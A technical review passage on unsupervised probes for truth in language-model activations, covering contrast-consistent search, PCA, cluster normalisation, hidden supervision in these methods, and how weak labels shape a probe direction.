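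The other unlabelled methods mostly find the same feature. K-means with two centres would split the data by the rival, because that leaves a signal variance of 1 within each group, while splitting by truth would leave 9. For CCS, suppose the two normalised activations in a pair are exactly opposite, at $d/2$ and $-d/2$. Without an offset, every direction then has a consistency loss of zero, so only the confidence loss can distinguish $u$ from $v$. If $\theta$ has length 4 and we ignore the noise, the scores along $u$ are 2 and −2, which gives a confidence loss of 0.014. Along $v$ they are 6 and −6, which gives about 0.000006. A probe along $u$ could reach the same loss if it were three times as long. But training starts with a short $\theta$ and stops after a fixed number of steps, which should favour $v$.

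Relative consistency doesn't solve this problem either. The difference version of the eigenvalue method ranks directions by the average of $-XY$, which here is a quarter of the average of $(w \cdot d)^2$, so it returns $v$ just as PCA does. The ratio version gives every direction a perfect score, so it can't choose between them. These methods recovered the answer at the full stop in Schouten and Bloem's data, where the competing variance evidently did not reverse within pairs. They can't help when a competing feature reverses as cleanly as truth does. Labels can help in that case, and the section on what weak labels add applies them to this same model.

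### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss itself gives no reason to expect this. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and define a probe by

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

Both parts of the loss are then zero:

$$\begin{aligned} L_{\text{consistency}} &= \left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0,\\ L_{\text{confidence}} &= \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0. \end{aligned}$$

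The second line holds because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ is always 0. The probe's final prediction is the average of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - (1 - h(q_i))$, which equals $h(q_i)$.

The rule can be arbitrary. For example, let $h$ be 1 when a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Is 22+59=237?" has two, so this probe answers yes to both with complete confidence. Its loss is zero, so even a probe that gave the right answers could not have a lower loss.

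A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, as those of real CCS probes do. We start with any probe and any set of yes-no answers we want it to give. Where the probe already gives the desired answer, we leave it unchanged. Everywhere else, we replace both of its probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$. The new probe gives all the answers we wanted and has the same loss as the old one.

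For example, suppose a pair has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so the probe answers yes. The swap changes them to 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer becomes no. The probabilities sum to 1.1 before the swap and 0.9 after it. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The theorem requires the symmetric confidence loss, which is the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, and is also 0.01 in both cases. With the original confidence loss, the swap would have reduced the loss from 0.04 to 0.01.

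The theorems show that these probes exist as functions of the questions but, as Farquhar and colleagues note, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. For example, nothing suggests that a model's activations have a direction for whether a question has an even number of letters.

On a small training set, though, a linear probe can fit many arbitrary labellings. If there are 1,000 pairs and each activation has 4,096 numbers, the probe has more than twice as many weights as the 2,000 activations it is trained on. Unless the activations have unusual dependencies, some linear probe can give confident, opposite answers within every training pair, for any labelling with equal numbers of yes and no. Most of these probes would be useless on new questions, so a low loss on so few pairs is weak evidence that the probe has found any real feature.

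A similar existence argument applies to supervised learning, because many functions agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. But labels rule out every function that contradicts them, while the CCS loss allows even a rule that gets every training question wrong. The solution CCS finds must therefore depend on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions before others that fit equally well. Experiments are needed to test whether that bias favours truth.

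### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues inserted rival features into prompts and checked what the probes learned. Most of their main results come from Chinchilla-70B. They also used T5-11B, an older model that Burns and colleagues had tested, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They reported results for every CCS seed, not just the one with the lowest loss.

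The simplest experiment used movie reviews. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, once followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive and once by a statement that it was negative. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half. The unlabelled methods predicted sentiment well on the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on the altered ones. On those prompts, PCA, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS seeds predicted the random word instead, with 100% accuracy.

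The results varied with the task and the model. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still found the right answer, because it lay along the first principal component and the random word along the second. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the random word. The random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, although some CCS seeds still learned them. On T5-11B, all the unlabelled methods were close to chance on the topic task, while logistic regression could solve it. The researchers conclude that the activations contained the answer but that it was not salient enough. However, they measured logistic regression on its own training data, so its accuracy could have come from overfitting.

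Random words are an artificial distractor, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A line such as "Alice thinks it is positive" followed each review, with her opinion chosen regardless of the actual sentiment. The text ended with "I think it is" and the answer word. The unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL, it took several mentions, and the CCS results varied more between random seeds.

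The wording of this prompt makes the result less surprising. If everyone copies Alice, her opinion is a good guess at what the speaker will say next, and Chinchilla was trained to predict the next word. A direction that tracks the expected answer would also track her opinion. The experiment still shows that the probes did not track the sentiment of the review, but the prompt had made the competing feature, Alice's opinion, important.

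In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt began with worked examples, and the task was to choose which of two topics fitted a short text. In the altered version, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, which she refused to name because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of each probe's axis meant "true", so a probe that detected Alice's opinion would be right about other topics and wrong about companies.

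Nearly half of the CCS seeds on Chinchilla picked up the rival feature. PCA and k-means did not, and they remained accurate on companies. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with every method. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the first two experiments, because a feature that PCA and k-means did not pick up can't have been the most salient one in the sense of variance.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the implied-opinion result on Mistral-7B or on two other models. On Mistral-7B, pair-difference PCA was 100% accurate on companies even with the altered prompt. A probe that followed Alice's opinion would have scored 0%, and no CCS probe scored close to that. They suspect that the smaller models represented Alice's view less clearly than Chinchilla did.

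The prompt did affect these smaller models' answers. On companies, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. So on Mistral-7B, an unlabelled probe recovered the right topic even though the model's output usually followed Alice. Cases like this motivated the methods, and this one limits how far we can generalise from the failures on Chinchilla.

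### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to test prompts without a deliberately added rival feature, comparing a plain prompt with two longer ones. One contained instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the other presented the same instructions as having been given to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both longer prompts improved the accuracy of the unlabelled methods, especially PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance with all three prompts.

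Someone without labels would have no reliable way to choose among these prompts. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that a method that really detected a model's knowledge should not depend on such details. That claim is slightly too strong, because an instruction to read questions literally can change what counts as the right answer, and may also change what the network computes.

Laurito and colleagues' version of the experiment separates these possibilities better. They considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and probe accuracy on that dataset varied too much to support a conclusion, so they used CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. The table gives the average accuracies on Mistral-7B.

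| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Pair-difference PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

A linear probe trained on labels recovered the answer equally well under all three prompts. With the longer prompts, PCA came within two percentage points of that probe, so these prompts evidently made truth more salient without making it easier for a labelled probe to recover.

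The last experiment compared the predictions of CCS and PCA. If two methods are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Farquhar and colleagues found that, in every setting they compared, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. They take this as evidence that the consistency rule contributes little to CCS.

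This agreement is fairly weak evidence because some questions are harder than others, so almost any two good classifiers will make some of the same mistakes and agree more often than if their mistakes were independent. The accuracy comparisons by Burns and colleagues, and the cases where Schouten and Bloem found that CCS and PCA differed widely, are better evidence of what the consistency rule adds.

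### How a random word can satisfy the consistency rule

The banana result is puzzling because both members of a pair end with the same random word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same score. If both texts got a probability of 0.99, the consistency loss would be 0.96, close to its maximum. When the results appeared, the researcher Sam Marks objected that CCS should not have learned a probe with such a high loss.

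Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the probe detects the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, not the random word alone. The features are that the text ends in "Banana" and that its answer word is "negative", and their XOR is true when exactly one of them is true. This is the same kind of probe as in the first theorem. In a banana pair it gives the "positive" text 1 and the "negative" text 0, and in a shed pair it does the reverse. Its loss is zero, and its final answer depends only on the random word.

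Writing each feature as +1 or −1 makes it easier to see why normalisation doesn't remove this feature. The exclusive-or is then the product of the two values, apart from the sign.

| Text ends with | Answer word | Random word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that the activations have a separate direction for each of the last three columns. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the "positive" texts from each "positive" text and the mean of the "negative" texts from each "negative" text, which removes the answer word. The random word remains after that step but cancels when we subtract one member of a pair from the other. The product already averages zero within each group, so normalisation doesn't change it. Its pair difference is +2 for banana and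 −2 for shed.

Truth is likewise the product of the answer word and the review's sentiment, because a statement that the review is positive or negative is true if the two match. The method can work only because this product remains after normalisation, and any other product involving the answer word can remain too.

The explanation requires the network to have a direction for the product, which directions for the two original features don't guarantee. If the network had only those two directions, the four texts would sit at the corners of a square, with the two whose product is +1 at opposite corners. No straight line could separate those two from the others. Marks thought it very unlikely that networks would represent such arbitrary combinations and set out to show that they don't.

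*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) found the opposite. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about the locations of cities, some of which contained the word "not", and trained linear probes on activations from LLaMA-2-13B. A probe could identify the exclusive-or of the name and the negation almost perfectly, although a network has no obvious reason to combine them. It still could after Marks subtracted the mean activations of the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does with "Yes" and "No".

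One explanation is that a large network represents almost everything by accident. To test this, Marks shuffled the network's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the weights' overall distribution. Probes on the shuffled network could still identify the name and the negation, but not their exclusive-or. The baseline for the exclusive-or is 75% accuracy, not 50%, because a probe that only detects whether at least one of the two features is present is right for three of the four combinations.

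The finding may not hold everywhere. In the discussion of Marks's experiments, another researcher reported a partial replication with a different model and Amazon reviews. Probes identified the name and the sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75%, no better than the baseline. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes for the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

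Contributors to that discussion proposed two main explanations. The network might compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that difference would carry information about their combination. Alternatively, such combinations might be useful, because a network with directions for two features and their exclusive-or can read any yes-no function of the two with a linear step. Under either explanation, the combinations could be less salient than the individual features, and Marks's plots suggest that they are. The negation and the name appeared along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth.

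However, low salience in the raw activations does little to stop CCS or PCA from finding the exclusive-or. Normalisation removes the answer word and subtraction within pairs removes the random word, so these two more salient features are gone before either method begins. The remaining features are the exclusive-or, truth and whatever else reverses within pairs. Shah's reply therefore shows how CCS could learn the random word without a high loss, and Marks's results make this mechanism credible, but neither shows directly that Chinchilla represented this particular exclusive-or.

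In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe for Alice's stated opinion might only be detecting whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the "positive" text repeats her word and the "negative" text does not. This feature has opposite values in the two texts of every pair and reveals her opinion, but the network can compute it without representing what she believes. Tracking repeated words would also help a network predict text.

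Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so people could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so more consistency rules might not exclude them. In a talk on the work, Farquhar and colleagues raise the possibility of looking for a difference between how networks represent truth and how they represent other features.

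If the probes in the stated-opinion experiment detected repeated words, that experiment is not evidence about characters' beliefs. The implied-opinion experiment is better evidence because Alice had not yet given a view on the text, but it worked on only one of the models the two groups tried. The claim about simulated beliefs is still plausible, but these results leave it mostly untested. The claim that an unlabelled method can find another feature instead of truth doesn't depend on that one.

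### Normalising within clusters

Shah doubted that more normalisation could solve the problem, because truth and the rival feature are both products involving the answer word, and a method that removed one might remove the other. Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation as a way around this. It uses the average of the two activations in a pair. Features that reverse within the pair cancel in this average, while features that both members share remain.

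The method computes this average for every pair and sorts the averages into clusters. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without requiring the number of groups in advance. Within each cluster, the method then normalises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately by subtracting their means and rescaling them. CCS or PCA then runs on the normalised activations as usual.

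In the banana example, the pair averages contain the random word but not the products, so the clusters should separate banana pairs from shed pairs. Every "positive" text in the banana cluster has a product of +1 and every "negative" text has −1. Subtracting each group's mean from its texts sets all these products to zero, and the same happens in the shed cluster. The truth feature remains if each cluster has a balanced mix of positive and negative reviews.

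Laurito and colleagues used Mistral-7B to repeat the experiments with random words and with Alice's stated opinion. They fitted each probe 50 times and kept 30% of the data for testing. They used cluster normalisation only in training and applied ordinary normalisation to the test data, because a useful probe should also work on questions that belong to none of the original clusters.

| Method | Random words, ordinary | Random words, clustered | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, clustered |
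|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Pair-difference PCA | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy for CCS in both experiments and for PCA with the random words, but it made almost no difference to PCA with Alice's opinion. Results on five other models were broadly similar, although on Phi-2 clustering made the probes worse in the opinion experiment.

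Alice's opinion also distracted the probes less here than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B fell to about chance accuracy on the sentiment, but only a few learned her opinion instead. Clustering didn't help with prompt wording. On CommonClaim, PCA had the same accuracy with and without clustering under all three prompts, and CCS accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

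The method assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation. This assumption could fail for movie reviews. The final statement is true in one text of each pair and false in the other, but both texts contain the same review, so if the network represents the review's sentiment, the pair average will contain it. If the clusters then separated positive reviews from negative ones, every "positive" text in a cluster would have the same truth value, and normalisation would remove truth just as it removed the random word.

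Cluster normalisation also depends on salience, because it works only if the competing feature is salient enough in the pair averages to form clusters and the right answer is not. Conditions in the random-word experiment were close to ideal, since two fixed words divided the data into equal halves.

A rival feature that is less uniform across prompts may not form such clusters. In one of their 2026 tests on more realistic data, Canavan and colleagues tried the method on school mathematics problems in which the prompt mentioned a professor's answer. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. The professor's answer varied from problem to problem, and the rival feature was which of two proposed solutions it matched. The pair averages may not have grouped clearly by this feature, in which case the method had nothing to remove.

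## How much supervision the unlabelled methods already use

CCS and pair-difference PCA search for a direction without using correct answers, so papers usually call them unsupervised. Sadiekh and colleagues, for example, describe CCS as working without any supervision. But people make several choices before and after the search, and they often use correct answers to do so. The table gives two ways of making each choice.

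| Choice | Without correct answers | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the pairs | Add "Yes" and "No" to a question | Put the right answer beside a wrong one |
| Balancing the answers | Take the questions as they come | Keep equal numbers of yes and no |
| Prompt | Average over many prompts | Keep the most accurate prompt |
| Layer | Keep the layer with the lowest CCS loss | Keep the most accurate layer |
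| Sign | Test the probe on conjunctions | Keep the more accurate sign |

### Writing the pairs

Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, credits contrast pairs with almost all of CCS's accuracy, so it matters how much people have to know to write them. Someone who writes a pair by adding "Yes" and "No" to a question only has to know that exactly one answer is right.

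Other pairs require more supervision. Two of the ten datasets that Burns and colleagues used ask for the topic of a text, with four possible topics in AG News and fourteen in DBpedia. For each text, they paired the correct topic with a random wrong one, which required the labels. If they had picked both topics at random, the pair would have included the correct one for only half of the AG News texts and a seventh of the DBpedia texts. In the remaining pairs, both answers would have been wrong, and the consistency rule would not have applied.

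This help can be measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Narrowing fourteen equally likely topics to two supplies $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8, bits per text and leaves one bit for the probe to find. Someone without labels could instead ask a separate yes-no question about each topic, but only one answer in fourteen would be yes, which causes problems for normalisation.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and separates three levels of supervision. Writing the pairs is supervised, because the writer has to know the facts. Finding the axis uses only the fact that the two statements differ in truth. Choosing which end of the axis means true takes one bit of supervision, and scoring the result is also supervised.

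The first level includes cases that require very different amounts of knowledge, though. A person can write "Is this proof correct?" without knowing the answer, but can't write a true and a false statement about the Sun without knowing what the Sun is. Canavan and colleagues also relied on known answers when they kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each of their mathematics problems.

### Balancing the answers

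Burns and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers in their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that nobody can guarantee that balance without correct labels. In the post's tests on unbalanced data, CCS became considerably worse on film reviews once the split reached 20/80, and on RTE, a dataset about whether one text implies another, once it reached 10/90.

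Normalisation causes part of the damage by subtracting the same amount from every pair difference. In the toy example where nine in ten answers are yes, it subtracts 1.6 from each difference along the truth entry. A question whose answer is yes but whose pair differed by only 1.5 would end up at −0.1, so even a probe pointing exactly along truth would get it wrong.

But subtracting a constant should hardly change how the questions rank, and on the film reviews AUROC fell along with accuracy, so the direction itself had probably become worse too.

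Canavan and colleagues found a less regular pattern on school mathematics. Training CCS and PCA on correct solutions alone made both much worse, as expected. Training them on incorrect solutions alone did no harm, which surprised the researchers because normalisation should remove truth in either case. The problem evidently varies with the data, but it is hard to avoid in tasks such as finding malicious code, where almost every example is harmless.

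### Choosing the prompt, the token and the layer

For their main results, Burns and colleagues averaged over 8 to 13 prompts per dataset, which requires no labels. But when they tested how few pairs CCS needs, they trained on the prompt that gave the model's own direct answers the highest accuracy, and measuring that accuracy requires labels. Their finding that CCS can sometimes work with a single pair therefore depends on a prompt they chose using labels.

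The text after the answer can affect the results as much as the question does. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, added phrases such as "That's right!" to the end of each text and read the activations there. In the last layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, CCS became much less accurate on some datasets, while logistic regression was unaffected. CCS was less affected eight layers earlier. The answer was still available in the last layer, but a researcher running only CCS, without labels, could not have measured the drop in accuracy.

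Some ways of choosing a layer use no labels. Burns and colleagues chose between a model's encoder and decoder by comparing the CCS loss. Canavan and colleagues instead used the layer where CCS was most accurate on their original mathematics problems, which requires labels for those problems.

Vicidomini measured how much choosing the best layer can inflate a score, using 45 pairs of common facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. In each of 200 runs, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs, repeated the whole procedure and recorded the highest held-out AUROC among the 29 layers. Although these labels were meaningless, the maximum averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in one run in twenty. The real labels gave 0.938, far more than the choice of layer could explain. An AUROC of 0.65 on so few pairs would be much less convincing.

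### Fixing the sign

Reversing a CCS or PCA direction flips every answer, and neither method determines which version is right. This sign ambiguity arises because the variance PCA measures is the same both ways, and the CCS condition that exactly one statement in each pair is true still holds when both answers are flipped.

Burns and colleagues tried both signs of the direction on the labelled test set and reported the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues still do much the same, choosing the sign with the higher AUROC. An unlabelled probe scored this way can't fall below 50%, but a labelled probe can on new questions, because it gets its sign from its training data.

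Taking the better sign gives a small advantage to a probe that guesses each answer independently. It raises the probe's expected accuracy from 50% to about 52% on 400 test questions, or to 59% on 20. The gain is much larger for a probe that is consistently wrong.

A few correct labels would be enough to choose the sign of a good probe. If a probe is 80% accurate with the right sign, a majority vote over five labelled questions picks that sign 94% of the time. For a 55% accurate probe, the figure is only 59%.

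The right sign can also differ between kinds of statement. Vicidomini fitted an axis to affirmative statements and got an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A sign fixed on affirmative statements would therefore usually rank true and false negated statements in the wrong order. Choosing the better sign separately for each test set would turn 0.079 into 0.921 and hide this failure.

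Burns and colleagues also propose a way to determine the sign without labels, based on the fact that a conjunction is true only if both of its parts are. If the probe correctly puts two statements, such as "Cats are mammals" and "22+59=237", at opposite ends of its axis, one is true and the other is false. "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must then be false, whichever part is true, so the end of the axis where it lands means "false". Joining the statements with "or" gives a true statement, which should land at the other end.

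The method can tolerate some mistakes by the probe. Suppose that half of the statements are true and that the probe is 80% accurate once its sign is chosen correctly, with independent errors. Two statements at opposite ends of its axis then differ in truth 68% of the time. Both are false another 16% of the time, so their conjunction is false 84% of the time, and a vote over many conjunctions should identify the correct sign.

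But the network has to represent the truth of compound statements along the same direction as the truth of simple ones. Normalisation is also a problem, because most conjunctions turned into yes-no questions will have the answer no, and normalising those questions separately would remove much of the truth feature. Adding an equal number of "or" questions should balance the answers.

Even a successful test would determine only the sign, not whose beliefs the probe tracks. Burns and colleagues said the idea was possible in principle but used test labels for their own results.

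### Why the mean difference needs labels

The mean-difference direction needs labels, even though every pair already provides one text for a "Yes" group and one for a "No" group. In the toy example, the difference between these two groups' means is (10, 0), which tracks only the answer word. Normalisation makes both means zero, so their difference no longer gives a direction.

Grouping the texts by truth does work. The normalised true texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Is 22+59=237? No", are both at (0, 1), and the two false texts are at (0, −1), so the true group minus the false group is (0, 2), which points along truth. But forming these groups requires knowing the answers to both questions.

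The same point holds for any number of pairs. Let $d_i$ be the difference of pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be +1 if its "Yes" text is true and −1 if its "No" text is. The mean-difference direction is

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i d_i.$$

If every $s_i$ is +1, this is the average pair difference, which normalisation has made zero. If someone chooses the signs at random, the contributions of truth mostly cancel. PCA instead uses the matrix

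$$\sum_{i=1}^n (s_i d_i)(s_i d_i)^\top = \sum_{i=1}^n d_i d_i^\top,$$

where the signs disappear because $s_i^2 = 1$. Vicidomini states this as a lemma: scrambling which member of each pair counts as true leaves the axis unchanged. PCA therefore needs one bit to fix its sign, while the mean difference needs a label for every pair.

Many programs subtract the average row by default before running PCA, but the lemma assumes that they do not. Subtracting it changes nothing for normalised "Yes" minus "No" differences, whose average is already zero. If each row is a true statement minus a false one, the average row is the mean-difference direction, and subtracting it could remove most of the truth feature.

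Labels can be easy to overlook when they are part of the dataset. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) takes pairs of ambiguous and clear sentences, subtracts the clear sentence's activation from the ambiguous one's, and averages the differences. The method has no separate labelling step, but the order of each pair acts as a label because it records which sentence is ambiguous.

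The labels could also come from another probe. In the discussion below Roger's post, Burns suggested sorting the texts by CCS's predictions and taking the difference between the two groups' means. This would need no human labels beyond those CCS already uses, but the new direction could reproduce CCS's mistakes.

### What a random probe can score

To test how much of CCS's accuracy came from training, Roger scored the random directions from which CCS starts, using the better of the two signs as usual. On some easy datasets, these untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy. Trained CCS probes did better, but comparing them with 50% would have exaggerated how much the training added.

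This result depends on choosing the sign. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the average accuracy before that choice is 50%. For example, if half of the directions are 75% accurate and the other half are 25% accurate, choosing the better sign for each makes them all 75% accurate.

A simple model connects this number to salience. Suppose truth accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance in the pair differences, and the rest is bell-shaped noise spread evenly over many dimensions. With the better sign, random directions then have an average accuracy of

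$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}.$$

This is 53% if truth accounts for 1% of the variance, 60% if it accounts for 10%, and 75% if it accounts for half. Real activations are less tidy, but an average of 75% suggests that truth was extremely salient in those pairs, which would have made an unlabelled method's task unusually easy.

Burns agreed that future work should use the random-probe baseline but thought Roger had undersold CCS, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. One of the two models Roger tested, UnifiedQA, had been trained to answer questions, and Roger had kept only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Canavan and colleagues now include random probes among their baselines and choose their sign the same way as for CCS.

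### How many truth-like features

A probe with the right sign may still track something other than truth. Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, argued that ruling out the alternatives would take little information. Burns hypothesized that a future model will consistently represent only a few features that obey the same logical rules as truth. Such a model might compute whether a claim is true and whether a person would believe it. Computing whether Bill Gates would believe it would be of little use unless the prompt called for it.

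If so, researchers could list the candidates by repeatedly searching for new ones. Burns imagined that identifying the model's own beliefs would then take one to three more bits of information, or perhaps ten. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 candidates.

Burns hoped to get even these bits without labels. On questions that no person can answer, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the model's beliefs should give confident ones. This test would fail when people are confident but wrong, as they would be about the fake diamond in the Alignment Research Center's example.

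Roger next tried to list the candidates by training a CCS probe, then another whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds when the probes were trained on all the datasets together. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%.

Combinations of these directions often work well too. There are $2^{20}$ ways to include or leave out each of the 20, so Roger argued that finding the right direction takes at least 20 bits, far more than the one to three Burns had imagined.

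Burns replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many planes can pass between them and sort the statements in nearly the same way. In a simple example Roger gave in the same discussion, every true statement is at (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, ..., −1). The coordinate directions are all perpendicular to one another, but each classifies every statement correctly, so they all produce the same labels.

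This is a good objection to counting directions. The accuracies also limit how much the first two probes' answers can differ. On a yes-no question, two probes disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong, so with error rates of 8% and 9%, they can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. On these datasets, many of the million combinations probably give almost the same answers, so choosing among them likely takes fewer than 20 bits.

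However, two probes could agree on every question people can check and still disagree on harder ones where the facts differ from what people believe. Burns guessed that current models may represent only what a person would say is true. If so, experiments on them can't yet test the hypothesis about future models.

Roger also used correct labels to compute the mean-difference direction, then removed it from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that the model has, in effect, just one truth-like feature. This is weak evidence, because removing the direction gives the true and false texts the same mean, and *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. The result would be much the same if the activations contained 20 distinct features that all correlated with truth. A commenter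 on Roger's post similarly suggested that the drop may reflect linear algebra more than anything about language models.

A more direct test would compare the 20 probes' answers on questions where common belief is wrong. If the probes still agreed, Burns's estimate of a few bits would look more plausible. If they split into many groups, the number of groups would be a better estimate of the information needed than the number of perpendicular directions.

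## What weak labels add

PCA returns the rival feature in the two-feature model because the pair differences alone do not show which feature is truth. Labels can show this even when many of them are wrong. Their usefulness depends less on the number of errors than on whether the errors correlate with a feature that a probe can detect in the activations.

### Three ways to turn labels into a direction

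With weak labels, the formula for the mean-difference direction stays the same, except that the label $y_i$ (+1 for "yes" and −1 for "no") takes the place of the correct answer for pair $i$:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i d_i.$$

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts this direction for the variation within each labelled group:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} m.$$

We compute $\Sigma$ by subtracting each group's mean from its pair differences and taking the covariance matrix of what remains. If the features vary independently along perpendicular axes, LDA divides each entry of $m$ by the variance along its axis, so a direction with a lot of variation unrelated to the labels counts for less.

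Logistic regression has no such formula. It searches for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\,\theta\cdot d_i}\right) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

A pair adds little to the first term if its score is large and has the same sign as its label, so pairs whose scores are near zero or have the wrong sign have the most influence. The second term is a regularisation penalty that keeps $\theta$ short.

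*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out that the three rules can disagree even when every label is right. Suppose truth moves an activation by (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature moves it by (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8). The mean difference points along the truth direction, (1, 0), but some true examples score only 0.4 along it. Without a penalty, logistic regression converges to the direction (0.8, −0.6), along which the unrelated feature has no effect and every true example scores 0.8. LDA also adjusts for the unrelated feature, and with unlimited data and equal covariance in the two groups, it finds the same direction as logistic regression.

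This tilt helps classify similar data, but the direction may be a worse guide to what the network uses. The researchers added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, the mean difference produced 77% of the full shift and logistic regression only 13%, although the two were about equally accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the shifts were 58% and 55%, so the advantage doesn't always carry over to larger models.

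### Labels flipped at random

The two-feature model had pair differences of $d = t\,u + 3s\,v + \text{noise}$, where $t$ is truth, $s$ is an independent rival and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose that a careless labeller flips 30% of the labels at random. The labels match $t$ on 70% of pairs, so the average of $yt$ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. They match $s$ only half the time, so the average of $ys$ is zero. The expected mean difference is therefore

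$$E[y\,d] = E[yt]\,u + 3E[ys]\,v = 0.4u.$$

The probe's vector still points along $u$. The label errors only make it shorter, which doesn't change the probe's answers. Given enough labels that are 70% accurate, the probe is about 98% accurate, as it would be with correct labels.

The probe may need many labels, because in a finite sample the labels will match the rival slightly more or less than half the time. The variance along $v$ is 9.25, so averaging $n$ pairs leaves a typical chance error of $\sqrt{9.25/n}$ in that direction. Keeping the probe within 10° of $u$, where it is 91% accurate, takes about 300 correct labels, or about 1,860 labels with 30% flipped. Flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels multiplies the number needed by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. LDA with a known covariance would need only about 34 labels with 30% flipped, because it divides the chance error along $v$ by 9.25. These figures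 include only the two feature directions, and noise in thousands of other dimensions would raise them.

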